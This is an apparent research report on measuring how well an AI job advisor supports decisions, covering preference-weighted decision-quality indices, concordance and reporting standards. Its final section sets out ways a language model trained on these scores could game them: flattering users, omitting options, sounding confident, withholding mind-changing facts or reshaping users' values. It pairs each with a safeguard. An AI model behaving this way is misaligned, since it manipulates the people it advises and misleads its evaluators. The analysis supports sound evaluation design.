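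*Assessing decision quality in patient-centred care requires a preference-sensitive measure* (Kaltoft, Cunich and colleagues, 2013) introduced the MyDecisionQuality index, which lets users set the weights. As early as possible in the decision process, people rate the importance of eight criteria. Four concern how clear they are about the options, the effects, the chances of those effects and how much each effect matters to them. The other four are trust in the information, support, control over the decision and commitment to acting on it. Straight after deciding, people rate how well the decision did on each criterion. The program rescales the importance ratings into weights that add up to 1, multiplies each weight by the decision's rating on that criterion and adds up the results, giving a score between 0 and 1.

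The index can show people what to work on. *Increasing User Involvement in Health Care and Health Research Simultaneously* (Kaltoft, Nielsen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which someone assigns a weight of 0.188 to being clear about what matters, but rates the decision only 0.3 on it. A perfect rating would add 0.7 × 0.188, or 0.132, to the score. The index also doesn't reward false clarity, because a person can be clear about the options and their chances and still find them evenly matched.

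Personal weights still make scores hard to compare. Suppose there are only two criteria, and two people both rate their decision 0.4 for knowing the effects and 0.9 for control. If one puts 80% of the weight on effects and the other puts 80% on control, they score 0.50 and 0.80 despite giving the same ratings. Kaltoft and colleagues advise care in interpreting average scores for this reason. Randomization removes much of the problem within a trial, though comparing scores from different trials remains risky. If people set their weights before researchers assign them to groups, the groups' weights will be similar on average, and a difference in scores will come mainly from the ratings.

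A more serious weakness is that people rate their own decisions, so an advisor that misleads them can still score well. Dowie and colleagues deliberately leave out measures of knowledge, later regret and whether choices match values, so their approach would not detect the misleading advice.

Salkeld and colleagues used the index in their trial of the prostate aid. The average score was 0.67 with the fixed list and 0.69 with the longer one, even though the two versions favoured opposite options for most men. The index may still be sensitive, because many men seem to have ignored the calculation. Afterwards, 60% of those with the fixed list and 68% of those with the longer one said they were likely to see a doctor about the test. (The abstract reports no difference in intentions, but the results section gives p = 0.005.) The index therefore seems more useful for helping individuals than for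 deciding which advisor is better. In the job trial it could be a secondary outcome, reported alongside separate results for knowledge, *b*, *c* and regret so that readers can weigh these for themselves.

### What the trial should report

Witteman and colleagues recommend that trials of values exercises report four outcomes, measured at different times:

- decisional conflict, before people decide
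- the decision or intention, when they make it
- concordance, once they have made it
- regret, ideally long enough afterwards to capture lasting effects.

They warn against using the values-clarity subscale of the Decisional Conflict Scale to measure concordance. The job trial would follow this scheme, but add a knowledge test and collect the values for the concordance score before the advice.

Witteman and colleagues also say that researchers still need to find out whether measuring concordance affects people's decisions. Rating attributes is itself a values exercise, so the group without an advisor would already have had some help, which could make the advisor look less useful than it is. Researchers could check by leaving out the ratings for a random part of that group and comparing the share who moved with the share in the rest of the group.

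Researchers can use the SUNDAE checklist to report the test. Sepucha, Abhyankar, Hoffman and colleagues present it in *Standards for UNiversal reporting of patient Decision Aid Evaluation studies* (2017). It has 26 items, according to the Canadian Frailty Network's *Evaluation of Decision Aids* (2018), including descriptions of the aid's intended users and the decision it covers. It also covers evidence that the measures are reliable and valid, which matters here because the values questionnaire would be new. Trenaman and colleagues found that trials reported such evidence for only 19% of new measures, compared with 41% of previously published ones, and cited no existing instrument for 7 of 12 concordance measures.

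A study of a language model should also report the exact model, its full instructions and whether it could remember earlier conversations, and include a sample of transcripts. The results may go out of date when the developer updates the model. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, recommend independent testing of AI tools for patients and periodic reassessment to catch changes in performance.

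### When a measure becomes a training target

Developers already train language models partly on people's reactions to their answers, and they could use scores from decision aid research in the same way. But a score can stop being a good sign of quality once someone optimizes for it (Goodhart's law), because training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone decide.

| Training target | An easy way to improve the score | A safeguard |
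|---|---|---|
| Low decisional conflict | Reassure people, or leave out an option | Include tied cases and test knowledge of every option |
| High MyDecisionQuality ratings | Praise the user's reasoning | Test knowledge as well |
| Knowledge | Drill the tested facts and skip the rest | Draw questions from a large, hidden bank |
| Low regret | Never mention the alternatives | Describe every option before asking about regret |
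| Match with later values | Change the values | Use values from before the advice |
| Match with earlier values | Confirm first impressions | Include cases in which new facts should change people's minds |
| Low *c* | Say very little | Require a higher *b* than with no advisor |

Scores based on how people feel are the easiest to raise. A model can raise them without saying anything false, for example by telling users they have clearly thought the decision through. Dullabh and colleagues mention early evidence that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy, so a model trained to reduce decisional conflict could succeed just by sounding sure. Simplifying the choice also works, since two attributes are easier to weigh than eight.

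Matching people's later values is harder, but a model can do it in the wrong way, by changing those values. Villiger describes how a film recommender can improve its predictions by changing its users' tastes. If it keeps suggesting the same type of film, people who keep watching may come to like that type, as predicted. A job advisor rewarded for agreement between people's choices and their later values could similarly learn to persuade them to care about whatever it recommends.

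Values that people recorded earlier, in a questionnaire hidden from the model, are a better target because the model has to find out what a person cares about to score well. But a model trained on this score would lose reward whenever someone changed their mind for a good reason, such as hearing from people who live with a colostomy, so it might learn to leave such information out. The score is therefore safer for evaluating a finished advisor than for training one.

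The comparisons between randomized groups are probably the hardest to game. Flattery alone is unlikely to raise *b* much above its level without an advisor, and an advisor that keeps *c* low by saying almost nothing would not raise *b* either. But developers can turn even a good trial into a training target by repeating it. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions of an advisor on 122 people each, and the true concordance rate is 45% for every version. The best of the 20 will, by luck, score about 8 points above the true rate on average. They would need to retest that version with new participants and a questionnaire that wasn't used to select it.
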